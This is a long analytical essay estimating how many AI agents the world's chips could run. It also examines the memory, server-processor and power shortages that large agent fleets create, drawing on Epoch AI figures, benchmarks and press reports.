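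The service in *MinT* records which adapter version produced each result, checks that a new version is compatible with the base model, and can restore an earlier one. These precautions are useful, but a compatible adapter can still behave badly, and someone has to notice the problem before anyone restores an earlier version.

A provider that gives agents private adapters also can't update the shared model freely, because an adapter works only with the model it was trained on. If Cursor's users had private adapters, Cursor would have to retrain and retest every adapter for each new checkpoint.

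### Keeping most of the weights in common

Sui and colleagues trained a separate adapter for each user to measure how much of it was specific to that user. They found that 32 directions of change, learned from other users' adapters, accounted for 54–68% of the changes in a new user's adapter, compared with less than 1% for randomly chosen directions.

LINEUP trains a shared set of small adapter parts on many users. For each request, it selects and combines parts according to the user's history and the question. It trains only eight numbers for each user, compared with 4.19 million for the private adapters in the same tests. LINEUP scored best on all 12 measures across six tasks, and its error in predicting users' ratings was 11.4% lower than that of the best alternative.

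Eight numbers per agent would solve the storage problem, and they probably limit how far an agent can drift from anything the provider has tested. But these tasks concern preferences and style, and eight numbers can hardly hold the structure of an unfamiliar codebase. The agent would still have to keep that structure in its context or notes.

Another compromise is one set of weights per organisation, which would let all the agents in a company share a batch. Jackson and colleagues say Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations and types of work. Testing 1,000 such versions on 1,000 tasks each would cost $440,000. But few companies have enough data to train this way as often as Cursor does. A thousand agents each producing 600,000 tokens a day would take almost two days to generate one billion, while Cursor uses billions for each five-hour cycle.

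## How many agents could today's chips run?

Published estimates of how many agents existing or planned chips could run mostly assume that the agents share weights. They still range from about 100,000 for one company to nearly two billion for the world. Some of that spread comes from different dates and chips, but much comes from the choice of what to divide by.

### Arithmetic, memory or tokens

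Dividing the computation the chips perform by the computation one agent needs gives an estimate of how many agents they could run, as does dividing the chips' memory by the memory one agent occupies. A third method divides the tokens the chips produce in a day by the tokens a day of human work would take, which gives a number of workers rather than agents.

The methods are easiest to compare on the same chips. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that by January the world's AI chips had the computing performance of more than 15 million H100s. The world's AI chips needed over 10 gigawatts of power, about twice as much as New York City.

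For the arithmetic, take a coding agent that works all day at the pace Zhu and colleagues recorded. It processes about 20 million new input tokens and writes 1.6 million. With Llama 3.1 70B and 119,000 tokens of context, each token takes about 452 billion FLOP, so the agent needs

21.3 million × 452 billion / 86,400 seconds ≈ 1.1 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second.

At the useful speed assumed earlier, 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, one H100 could run 3.6 of these agents, and 15 million H100s could run 54 million. If the agents used DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which takes only 41 billion FLOP per token, the same chips could run about 600 million.

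The four H100s in the earlier example have enough memory for four Llama sessions of this length or about 430 DeepSeek sessions. At the same ratio, 15 million chips could hold 15 million Llama agents or 1.6 billion DeepSeek agents in memory.

Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that OpenAI served its models on the equivalent of about 480,000 H100s and produced about 19 trillion tokens a day, or about 40 million per H100. At that rate, 15 million H100s would produce about 590 trillion tokens a day. The table uses Epoch AI's two figures for the number of tokens in a working day and its figure for the computation a human brain performs.

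| What the estimator divides by | Result for 15 million H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic of a human brain | 6 million workers |
| Memory for a Llama 3.1 70B session | 15 million agents |
| Arithmetic of a Llama 3.1 70B agent | 54 million agents |
| Tokens GPT-5 uses on a day's worth of software tasks | 74–740 million workers |
| Arithmetic of a DeepSeek-V4-Flash agent | 600 million agents |
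| Memory for a DeepSeek-V4-Flash session | 1.6 billion agents |
| Tokens in a day of human thought | 2.5 billion workers |

The highest answer is about 400 times the lowest, though the chips are the same.

An agent needs both arithmetic and memory, so the smaller of the two counts is the limit. Memory limits Llama to 15 million agents, which would leave most of the chips' arithmetic capacity unused. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) describes this situation, in which chips serving agents use little of their arithmetic capacity or memory bandwidth because their memory has no room for more sessions. DeepSeek's compressed cache leaves room for more agents, so arithmetic becomes the limit, at 600 million.

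The arithmetic counts are generous because they use the 40% of peak speed assumed for training, while Epoch AI assumed only 5–30% for serving. At 10%, the DeepSeek count falls to 150 million. The memory counts are probably too low, because they include space for every agent's cache even while its tools run, when a provider can move some caches elsewhere. Newer chips also tend to have more memory per unit of computing performance than the H100.

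### OpenAI's seven million digital workers

Two early estimates were forecasts about models that did not yet exist, so they depend on guesses about the model as well as the chips. In 2024, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the chips used to train a powerful future model could run millions of copies of it, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed, which he called a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario published in 2025, predicted that by the end of 2027 one leading company would run about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed, using only 6% of its compute.

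Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate used GPT-5, a model that people could already test. It started from press reports that OpenAI had chips equivalent to about 1.1 million H100s, of which 44% served users. Those serving users could do around 10²⁵ FLOP a day. Epoch AI guessed that GPT-5 had between 50 and 300 billion active parameters. Each token would then take 100 to 600 billion FLOP, so OpenAI could process roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day.

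An estimate based on usage was similar. ChatGPT was probably sending 4 billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens each, that makes 16 trillion tokens a day, and adding a quarter for outside developers brings the total to 20 trillion. Epoch AI combined the two approaches and got a median of 19 trillion.

Converting tokens into workers is harder. People think at around 380 words per minute, according to Epoch AI, which comes to about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by that figure gives 80 million workers, if a token from GPT-5 achieves as much as a token of human thought.

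The other conversion uses software tasks from METR, which measures the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour. At that rate, an eight-hour day of work takes 0.8 to 8 million tokens, so OpenAI's daily output corresponds to 2.4 to 24 million workers.

Epoch AI's combined estimate is 7 million workers, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The median is close to the middle of the METR range, so the thinking-speed figure seems to have had little influence on it. That is probably good, because the METR figure is at least based on work that the model did. But the number of tokens needed to match a person's work varies a lot between tasks. Epoch AI points out that GPT-5 can translate a text with far fewer tokens than a person would think while translating it.

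If each agent processes 21.3 million new tokens a day, a figure based on the recordings of coding agents, 19 trillion tokens a day are enough to run about 900,000 agents without a break. Each would work 168 hours a week, 4.2 times as many as a full-time employee, so together they would work the hours of 3.8 million people. That is about half of Epoch AI's median, which is surprisingly close for two figures calculated so differently. The 3.8 million may be too high, because long contexts need attention arithmetic and memory that Epoch AI's per-token estimate leaves out.

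### Why a brain gives a much smaller number

Some earlier estimates divided the available compute by the computing power of a human brain. Using 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for the brain, the calculation for OpenAI is

10²⁵ / (10¹⁵ × 86,400) ≈ 116,000 workers,

which Epoch AI rounds to 100,000. It describes this as around 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but 7 million is only about 70 times 100,000. A factor of 500 would fit an estimate of 50 million.

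The gap arises because the brain-based estimate assumes far more computation per worker. A brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second does 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in a day. At 350 billion FLOP per token, the middle of Epoch AI's range, GPT-5 needs 8.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP to produce 240,000 tokens, about a thousandth of the brain's daily total. Even at the 8 million tokens implied by METR's more expensive tasks, it needs about a thirtieth of that total.

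Dividing the chips' total computing power by the brain's assumes that software needs as much arithmetic as a brain to do the same work. That might be roughly right for a system that can do everything a person can, but it is a poor guide to how many current agents the chips can run. The brain's computing power is also poorly known, as Epoch AI acknowledges, and if it were ten times lower, the count would be ten times higher.

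### Epoch AI's count for 2027

Jason Li estimates that the AI chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once with the best models, or billions with efficient open models (*How many AI agents could run on the AI chips shipped through 2027?*, Epoch AI, 2 October 2026).

*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) uses the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to estimate how many agents could run at once, because HBM limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make. It converts the HBM expected to ship from 2025 to 2027 into a number of GB300s, recent Nvidia chips, and multiplies by the number of agents that one GB300 can run at a time. An agent here means one continuously running session of a model like those behind Claude Code or Codex.

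The estimate uses the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to work out how many chips there will be, rather than dividing memory by the size of a session. It takes the number of agents per chip from serving benchmarks and from the cost of an hour of an agent's work. The cost is presumably a substitute for direct measurements, since outsiders cannot load a closed model onto a chip and count the sessions it handles.

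Even the amount of memory in chips already sold is uncertain. Epoch AI calculates it by multiplying estimated chip sales by the memory in each type of chip. Its sales data do not separate Nvidia's H100 from the H200, which has 76% more memory, so Epoch AI estimates the changing mix of the two from six public data points.

The choice of model makes far more difference than this. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives a breakdown of the estimate for five models, with these at the two ends:

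| Model running on the same chips | Agents at once | Full-time workers with the same total hours |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 30–60 million | About 130–250 million |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.9 billion | 8 billion |

Changing only the model multiplies the number of agents by between 30 and 60. The count for DeepSeek is also easier to check, because it is based on benchmarks of an open model that anyone can run.

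All these figures include chips not yet made. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that quarterly sales of computing power have grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024. If memory shipments grow at the same rate throughout the three years, a little over a quarter of the total had shipped by the end of September 2026. Those chips could run about 9 to 46 million agents on the best models, or about 500 million on DeepSeek V4 Pro. If memory shipments grow more slowly than computing power, a larger share has already shipped and today's chips could run more agents. Li and Bye also warn that delivered chips may have to wait for data centres to be built.

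### Longer contexts and impatient users

Context length matters almost as much as the model. For Llama 3.1 70B, it changes the memory count as follows:

| Context | Cache per session | Sessions on four H100s | Sessions on 15 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 tokens | 9.8 GB | 18 | 68 million |
| 119,000 tokens | 39 GB | 4 | 15 million |
| 262,000 tokens | 86 GB | 2 | 7.5 million |

A persistent agent will usually be near the bottom of this table unless its harness compacts its context often. An estimate based on short conversations could therefore be too high by a factor of nine.

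The number of agents also depends on how fast each one has to respond, because batching more sessions together slows down every agent in the batch. With four Llama sessions, the four H100s read 296 GB from memory to generate one token for each session. This takes at least 22 milliseconds, so each session gets at most about 45 tokens per second. If each session needs 60 tokens per second, the chips can serve only two.

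The number of agents a chip can run means little without the speed at which it runs them, and some benchmarks now specify that speed. NVIDIA describes AA-AgentPerf, a test by Artificial Analysis that counts how many coding agents a system can support while keeping each agent's output above a set speed. According to *AA-AgentPerf Methodology*, the test counts results only from periods when all the agents have been active for at least 30 seconds. It also divides the system's total output by its power use and its rental price.

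### Capacity is growing faster than arithmetic

Because agents need so much memory, measuring chips by arithmetic speed alone understates how quickly capacity has grown. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) proposes an index that also accounts for memory and the connections between chips. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li) applies this index to the chips sold so far.

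*Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian account of that analysis, explains that the index estimates how many requests a chip can handle at once if each has 262,000 tokens in the cache and about 1,000 new ones. Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, the total for all chips grew 4.6-fold, with a 90% interval of 4.2 to 5.1, while their combined peak 8-bit computing speed grew only 2.6-fold. At the slower rate, the stock of 15 million H100-equivalents and the counts based on it would have doubled between January and October.

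Nvidia's Blackwell chips, including the GB300, account for most of the difference. They supplied about 73% of the estimated capacity for agents but 50% of the peak arithmetic. By the index, one GB300 is equivalent to eight H200s.

The index figure is calculated, and it leaves out how well the software uses the hardware. When Epoch AI checked it with Kimi K3, a large open model, the GB300's real output was about half of what the index implied. Agent counts based on theoretical capacity could easily be twice what operators achieve.

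Epoch AI also expects growth to slow. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much capacity for agents as those sold a year earlier, a smaller increase than for the whole stock. Nvidia's next platform, Vera Rubin, should have about 2.2 times the GB300's capacity per chip, a much smaller gain than the previous upgrade brought.

### How much compute is already in use

These counts assume that the chips do little besides run agents. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that OpenAI used 56% of its compute for training and experiments and the other 44% to serve ChatGPT users and outside developers.

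The companies with the best-known agents also control only part of the world's chips. Epoch AI found that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20–30% of global AI compute in 2025. The rest belonged to or served others, including Google and Meta, which need AI chips for their own models and other products.

If Anthropic and xAI divided their compute as OpenAI did, the three companies used about 9–13% of the world's total to serve models, or 1.3 to 2 million of 15 million H100s. Without other users, these chips could run 1.3 to 2 million agents on Llama 3.1 70B, each with 119,000 tokens of context, or 50 to 80 million on DeepSeek-V4-Flash at the generous speed used above.

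Li and Bye make a similar allowance when they estimate the revenue from agents. They assume that only 20% of the compute serves paying customers, and find that AI companies would earn between $2.6 and $5.3 trillion a year at current prices. The leading developers' revenues will reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027 if they keep growing fivefold per year.

A fifth of the 30 to 60 million Fable 5 agents would work about 53 to 105 billion hours a year. If the revenue range refers to those agents, customers would be paying about $50 an hour for an agent's time. That is more than the $33 an hour a Fable 5 agent would cost at the recorded pace, but the recordings include time agents spent waiting for tools.

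Duane McMullen, a reader of the article, objected that "current prices" is a big assumption when prices halve every quarter. At the 47% quarterly decline that Epoch AI measured for a fixed level of ability, an hour of the same work would cost about 4% of its current price after five quarters, and the revenue from these agents would be only $110 to $220 billion. Companies would avoid some of that fall by selling newer, better models at higher prices.

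### How many agents are running now

Few companies publish how many agents they run. Anthropic said in September 2026 that about 30,000 agents were running at the same time on its most-used internal platform. That is a thousandth or less of the 30 to 60 million Fable 5 agents estimated for 2027, though the figure covers only one platform for one company's staff.

If thirty thousand agents ran Fable 5 around the clock at the pace of the recorded coding agents, their tokens would cost $8.6 billion a year at list prices. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion a year. The agents' bill would equal over a fifth of that, though running them would presumably cost Anthropic less than the list price.

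Data from OpenRouter, which passes developers' requests to many different models, show how much outside customers use agents. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* reports that OpenRouter's agents used 7.3 trillion tokens in August and its human users 1.4 trillion. Agents first used more tokens than people in February, and their use had grown 14-fold since then, compared with 2.8-fold for people.

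More than 85% of the agents' tokens came from the cache, so the five-to-one ratio overstates how much computation agents require. OpenRouter also guesses which traffic comes from agents, using clues such as the number of tool calls and the gaps between requests, and it puts some traffic in a mixed category.

These tokens would support surprisingly few full-time agents. The 7.3 trillion appears to be a daily figure, since the chart shows a seven-day average. A coding agent running nonstop reads about 470 million tokens a day, so OpenRouter's agent traffic could support about 15,500 of them. The traffic probably came from many more agents, each running for a small part of the day. OpenRouter handles only some of the world's AI traffic, and most large customers don't need to use it.

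Google's models processed a larger total, 980 trillion tokens in July 2025, or a little over 30 trillion a day, according to reports cited by Epoch AI. That would have been enough to run roughly 70,000 coding agents continuously. Google's traffic has probably grown a lot since then, but a persistent agent clearly uses far more tokens than a person using a search engine.

### An agent that runs and a worker who can be replaced

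The agents in Li and Bye's range for the best models would work as many hours as about 140 to 700 million full-time employees. For comparison, the United States has around 100 million knowledge workers. Li and Bye say that they compare only hours, and that agents can work much faster than people but with varying quality.

Differences in speed between agents and people can change the comparison by a factor of 100, depending on the work. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (March 2026) counted 6.8 million digital employees and suggested that they could produce as much code and as many documents as 68 to 680 million people. However, it estimated that they would be no faster than a person, and often slower, when using ordinary desktop software. On OSWorld, a test of such tasks, the best agent at the time succeeded about as often as people did (72.7% against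 72.4%), but agents needed 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps.

An agent that succeeds as often as a person may still need someone to check its work. At the recorded pace, an agent finishes about 14 requests an hour. If a person spends four minutes checking each one, checking a single agent's work takes 56 minutes of every hour. Running 33 million agents day and night would then take almost 140 million full-time checkers. The agents can replace that many workers only if people can trust most of the results without checking them, or software can test them.

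Having many agents also helps less when the work is hard to divide. A thousand agents can check a thousand invoices at once, but they can't finish a single experiment a thousand times sooner. Phil Trammell argues in a report for Epoch AI that even millions of automated researchers might speed up progress less than expected, because someone has to split up their work, coordinate it and combine the results. According to Stewart, Epoch AI's new test found that the best models can't yet automate AI research. The number of agents that the world's chips can run is therefore not yet the main constraint on automating that research.

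## Which supplies run short as agents multiply?

Besides AI chips, every agent needs processor cores and ordinary memory for its sandbox, and all of this equipment needs electricity. Buyers had trouble getting each of these in 2026, but the causes differ, and so does the time it takes to produce more.

### Memory for AI chips and for everything else

The supply of AI chips depends largely on high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Engadget's *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem* attributes the shortage of graphics chips, which include most AI chips, to memory supply. Manufacturers make HBM, a form of DRAM, from the same silicon wafers as ordinary memory, and they have shifted production towards it because it sells for roughly 30% more. A Samsung executive expects HBM to make up nearly 30% of all DRAM production in 2027, up from 20% in 2026.

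Agents increase demand for both high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which holds their KV caches, and ordinary memory, which holds their sandboxes. Moving idle caches out of HBM only shifts the demand to ordinary memory, which comes from the same factories. Engadget reports that AI data centres will use about 70% of the world's DRAM this year, and that three companies (Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron) make about 90% of it.

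Prices have risen accordingly. Sözcü's *Parasını verseler de alamayacaklar*, a report in the Turkish press, gives the contract price of a common 2 GB memory chip as about $8.70 in October 2025 and $48 in September 2026. At those prices, the memory for one agent costs:

| Use | Memory | October 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median sandbox at its peak | 0.8 GB | $3.50 | $19 |
| Sandbox with a 12 GB allowance | 12 GB | $52 | $288 |
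| Idle KV cache, Llama 3.1 70B at 119,000 tokens | 39 GB | $170 | $936 |

Spread over four years, $288 is about 20 cents a day, compared with $15 a day for the cheapest current model. Availability may matter more than price. The head of TeamGroup, a Taiwanese memory company, warned in November that some customers might not find what they need in 2027 even if they are willing to pay.

Memory factories take years to build. Root.cz's Czech report *Nedostatek pamětí může trvat až do roku 2030, říká výrobce SK Hynix* mentions a $13 billion SK Hynix plant that will not start production until 2030. SK Hynix expects demand to exceed supply until then. Samsung expects the shortage to be worse in 2027 than in 2026 and to last through 2028 (Chen, 2026, *Samsung*). TeamGroup's head thinks supply and demand could balance in the second half of 2028 at the earliest.

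All of these forecasts come from companies that sell memory, and a customer who expects years of shortage is more likely to sign a long contract. Samsung is moving 60–70% of its capacity into binding multi-year agreements. SK Hynix has already committed more than half of its 2027 and 2028 capacity, according to *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (Ganglani, 2026).

*Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand* (Wang, 2026) describes investors' worry that record spending on data centres will end in oversupply, and *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) also raises the risk of overcapacity. In late October, SK Hynix's shares were still just over 50% below their mid-year peak, despite record profits. A memory shortage through 2027 seems very likely, given the prices and the time it takes to build factories. A shortage through 2030 would also require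 AI companies to keep increasing their spending for four more years, and nobody can know whether they will.

Circuit boards are also in short supply, though the problem is smaller. According to TechRadar's *First RAM, now circuit boards*, boards for AI servers have three to five times as many layers as conventional ones, so each takes more material and factory time. In April, a director at the chip company Broadcom said that lead times had grown from six weeks to six months. The 30-month lead time in some headlines comes from one unnamed supplier and applies only to some orders.

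### From two weeks to six months for a server processor

Data centres built for chatbots needed few general-purpose processors (CPUs), usually one for every four to eight AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Demand for data center CPUs has surged, and AI agents are responsible*. Manufacturers planned for that ratio, but agents also use CPUs to run compilers, tests, browsers and other tools.

The Tom's Hardware article *Meta's multi-billion-dollar Graviton deal highlights intensifying CPU shortages in AI infrastructure* reports that by spring 2026, the wait for server processors had grown from about two weeks to about six months. Prices had risen by 10–20% since March. Intel estimated its unmet demand in the billions of dollars. Some power-management and control chips also took 35 to 40 weeks to arrive, which led the research company TrendForce to cut its forecast for growth in server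 shipments from 20% to 13%.

In the same period, Meta signed a contract with Amazon Web Services (AWS) for tens of millions of cores of Graviton5, Amazon's own processor. Meta already had deals for AI chips worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The AWS contract is for ordinary processors to run agents and lasts at least three years. A Graviton5 has 192 cores, so every ten million cores require about 52,000 processors. At the 1.5 cores per agent that *Beyond Energy* allowed in its tests, ten million cores could run 6.7 million sandboxes at once.

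AWS was meanwhile trying to free up its own processors. The Information reported this in August in *AWS Tells Engineers to Cut CPU Waste Amid Crunch* (2026), and 董's *Agentic AI新趋势*, on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, relays the details. In May, AWS executives told engineers to save computing capacity wherever they could, including ordinary processors, and set deadlines for reducing their use later in the year. Teams began shutting down idle servers so that AWS could offer them to customers. An engineer with several years at AWS said that getting processor capacity used to take hours but now took days, and that this could delay projects.

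AWS replied that it still meets the needs of the vast majority of its internal and external customers despite heavy demand, and that it has always worked with its teams to use servers efficiently. Both accounts can be true, since a company short of capacity would naturally make its own engineers wait before making paying customers wait. A consultant who helps businesses use AWS had seen no shortage of capacity that customers had reserved by contract. But it had become harder to get large numbers of spot instances, which are spare servers that AWS sells at a steep discount and can take back with two minutes' notice. Spot instances would suit many agents, because a provider can save an agent's sandbox and restore it on another machine.

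The supply of processors will grow slowly. Tom's Hardware's *Intel shifts production capacity from consumer to server CPUs* reports that revenue from Intel's data-centre division was nearly 80% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year before, and that demand still exceeded supply. Intel is converting factory space in Oregon from laptop chips to server chips, which should add output in the second half of 2027, and an expansion in Ireland should follow by the end of that year. Intel is also short of substrates, the layered bases on which it mounts its chips, and expects about 40% more of them in the second half of 2027. It therefore expects the first half of 2027 to be especially difficult.

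Buyers in China also face a shortage of server CPUs. Hsiao (2026) reports in *Server CPUs are AI boom's next scarce commodity* that suppliers are pushing Chinese cloud companies into long-term commitments. Long waits can make demand look higher than it is, because buyers order early and sometimes from several suppliers at once.

### Testing the sellers' ratios

Intel and Arm have offered different measures of how much agents increase the need for processors. Intel said in April that the ratio of processors to AI chips had moved from 1:8 to 1:4, and in July that it was close to 1:1. Rene Haas, chief executive of the processor designer Arm, said in March that a typical AI data centre needs about 30 million processor cores per gigawatt of power and that agents will raise this to 120 million.

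Both companies profit if customers believe them. Haas, who called the 120 million figure conservative, gave his figures at the launch of the first processor Arm sells under its own name. The Next Platform's *Arm Comes Full Circle With Homegrown, AI-Tuned Server CPU* (2026) reports that Arm expects $15 billion in revenue from these processors by 2031.

Intel's ratio is hard to interpret. With lead times of six months, data centres can't have quadrupled their processors per AI chip between April and July, so the later figure presumably describes new orders or planned systems. The ratio also counts all chips equally, although a server processor may have 48 cores or 192, and the newest AI chips do several times the work of an H100.

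Independent measurements show that tools take up much of an agent's time. Raj and colleagues found that tools running on CPUs accounted for up to 88% of the total delay in the agents that relied on them most. A later paper, *Characterizing CPU-Induced Slowdowns in Multi-GPU LLM Inference* (2026), cites the same work but gives the maximum as 90.6%. That figure may be the source of a broader claim, which Tom's Hardware attributes to TrendForce, that CPUs cause nearly 91% of all delay. Chang and colleagues found that tools and their environments took at least as long as the model in only half of the applications they tested.

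Multiplying the cores each agent needs by the number of agents the AI chips can run gives a better estimate of how many processors to buy than delay does. An agent that waits 30 seconds for a website has a long delay but barely uses a core.

AI chips used 55–59% of the power in the server that Luo and colleagues measured, so a 700-watt H100 and its share of the server's other power use come to about 1.2 kilowatts. Cooling might raise this to 1.4 kilowatts, and at that rate a gigawatt would power about 714,000 H100s. By the arithmetic used earlier for the world's chips, each H100 could run one coding agent on Llama 3.1 70B, or 10 to 40 on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, depending on whether the chip reaches 10% or 40% of its peak speed.

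*Beyond Energy* gives each agent 1.5 cores, but other work needs more. In *TideSand*, a Berkeley study (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), the standard allowance for one set of tool calls was 8 cores and 16 GB of memory.

| Model on the AI chips | Agents per gigawatt | Cores, at 1.5 per agent | Cores, at 8 per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.7 million | 1.1 million | 5.7 million |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 10% of peak | 7 million | 11 million | 57 million |
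| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 40% of peak | 29 million | 43 million | 229 million |

Only the last combination, at 229 million cores, exceeds Arm's estimate of 120 million, and it would not fit in a gigawatt. Techzine lists Arm's new chip at 136 cores and 300 watts, or about 2.2 watts per core, so 229 million cores would draw another 500 megawatts. Arm's 120 million cores would draw about 265 megawatts, more than a quarter of the gigawatt.

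The table covers only sandboxes. Data centres also need cores to feed the AI chips, run the harnesses and store data, and Arm's starting figure of 30 million presumably includes these. Newer AI chips run more agents per watt than the H100, which would raise the figures in every row. Arm's estimate is therefore possible for a data centre that runs efficient models and reserves many cores for each agent, but it looks far too high for large models with long contexts.

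Installed equipment is a poor guide to need, as the server in Luo and colleagues' experiment shows. The server had two processors, with 96 cores in total, for two AI chips, which is already a ratio of 1:1 and about 68 million cores per gigawatt. The processors drew no more power when the server ran one coding agent (333 watts) than when it handled ordinary chat without tools (about 340 watts).

### The power for a million agents

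The same assumptions give the electricity that a fleet of agents would draw. If *n* agents run continuously, *k* of them on each H100, the total is

*P* = *n* × (1,400/*k* + *s*) watts,

where *s* is the power for one sandbox. With 1.5 cores at 2.2 watts each and 12 GB of memory, which takes about 0.7 watts at the rate Luo and colleagues measured, a sandbox draws 4 watts. Doubling this for the rest of the machine and its cooling gives *s* = 8.

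| Model | Power per agent | One million agents | 33 million agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B (*k* = 1) | 1,408 W | 1.4 GW | 46 GW |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (*k* = 10) | 148 W | 150 MW | 4.9 GW |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (*k* = 40) | 43 W | 43 MW | 1.4 GW |

Epoch AI's low estimate is that the chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 million agents on the best models. Those models are closed, so nobody outside the companies knows which row of the table they resemble. The table's power figures are probably too high for these chips, because most of them will be more efficient than the H100.

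The sandbox uses very little of the power in the first row but almost a fifth in the last. With 8 cores per agent instead of 1.5, it would use more power than the model.

The world's AI chips needed over 10 gigawatts in January. If they drew that much all year, they would use about 88 terawatt-hours, or 0.3% of the roughly 32,000 that the world consumes. Servers and cooling might double that figure. The 46 gigawatts in the table would come to about 400 terawatt-hours a year, or 1.3% of world consumption. World electricity production has grown by as much as 1,500 terawatt-hours in a single year, so the total supply of electricity is not the main difficulty.

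The difficulty is getting enough power to a particular building. Power stations and grid connections usually take years to plan and build, whereas servers take months to arrive. Even a finished building may have too little power. In *Business development in the agentic AI era puts CPUs first* (Anthony, 2026), a Dell manager recalls that companies planned for 15 to 20 kilowatts per rack (a cabinet of servers) and often ran out of power before the rack was full. That is enough for 12 to 16 H100s at 1.2 kilowatts each. Dell sells servers designed for this limit, but the limit is real for any company that wants to run agents in its existing rooms.

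Operators can't save much power by slowing the chips down. When Luo and colleagues capped each AI chip at 400 watts, the model generated text as fast as before, but the chips had been drawing only about 420 watts. A 300-watt cap cut the speed to a third. Giving each chip more work helps much more. As the load on the server rose from 1 to 16 chat requests per second, its power rose by 16% while its output almost quadrupled. A fleet's power therefore depends mostly on how many chips are switched on, and the best way to reduce it is to run more agents on each chip.

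### Cheaper agents, and more of them

Software could ease all of these shortages by reducing what each agent needs. This is already happening fast on the model's side. Li and colleagues looked up October 2026 prices for models that score at least 50% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work. The cheapest such model released in November 2025 cost $4.50 per million tokens, while the cheapest released in July 2026 cost 11 cents, about one-fortieth as much.

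The price of renting processors and memory from AWS hardly changed over the same period, so the sandbox takes up a growing share of an agent's cost. Li and colleagues ran three OpenAI models on a newer version of the test, at their highest reasoning setting:

| Model | Sandbox's share of total cost | Largest possible saving from a cheaper model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 16.4% | 83.6% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.5% | 66.5% |
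| GPT-6 Luna | 74.2% | 25.8% |

The last column shows what a customer would save if the model were free. An agent on GPT-6 Luna would cost only about a quarter less, so further cuts in the cost of such cheap models will do little to lower the price of an agent unless sandboxes also become cheaper.

TideSand, a system built by Li and colleagues, puts more sandboxes on a machine than it could serve if all of them were busy. A small program between the agent and the model watches for tool calls. If the machine has too few free cores, the program holds back the model's reply until there are enough, and to the agent this looks like a slow model. While the agent waits for the model, TideSand moves the sandbox's memory to disk and brings it back just before the next tool call. If too many tools still run at once, TideSand stops some, restores their sandboxes to a saved state and repeats the calls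 later.

With Claude Sonnet 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on three sets of tasks, machines completed 3.8 to 10 times as much work as when each sandbox had its own reserved cores and memory. Dividing an allowance of 8 cores per agent by those factors would give an effective 0.8 to 2.1 cores per agent, a range that includes the 1.5 in *Beyond Energy*.

Simpler forms of sharing already exist, but they can mislead an agent. If an agent is testing how fast its program runs and gets six cores instead of ten, it may discard a good change because another agent was busy at the time. On a set of program-speedup tasks, scores under TideSand were 19 times closer to scores on reserved machines than scores under ordinary sharing were. TideSand needs no new hardware, so operators could adopt it long before Intel's extra capacity arrives. But the results come from the system's own developers, and swapping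 memory to disk works only if the disks are fast enough.

The objection is that operators will use the savings to run more agents. Economists call this a rebound, and in a shortage it happens almost automatically because other customers are waiting for the freed capacity. 董 reports that Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, attributed part of the company's cloud growth to managing its processors and AI chips more efficiently, and said that such gains quickly turn into revenue.

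If each agent needs a fraction *f* of the resources it used before, total use still rises whenever the number of agents grows by a factor of more than 1/*f*. As a rough example, agents' token use on OpenRouter grew 14-fold between February and August. If the computation per token had fallen as quickly as the price of a fixed level of ability, by 47% a quarter, each token would have needed 28% as much computation after two quarters. Total computation would still have risen almost fourfold (14 × 0.28).

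This probably overstates the rebound. OpenRouter's customers may have adopted agents mainly because the models improved, and many would have done so at the old price. Prices can also fall faster than the amount of computation needed. But the example suggests that demand for AI chips can keep growing despite very large efficiency gains. The balance between efficiency and demand looks worse for CPUs, since a more efficient model doesn't reduce the number of cores needed to run a test suite.

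Efficiency gains are therefore unlikely to end the processor and memory shortages before new factories open, though they will let the same equipment run many more agents. A cut in AI spending could end the shortages sooner. Ganglani reports that the Bank of Korea estimates such a cut could leave South Korea's exports, which depend heavily on memory chips, as much as $100 billion below the bank's earlier forecast.
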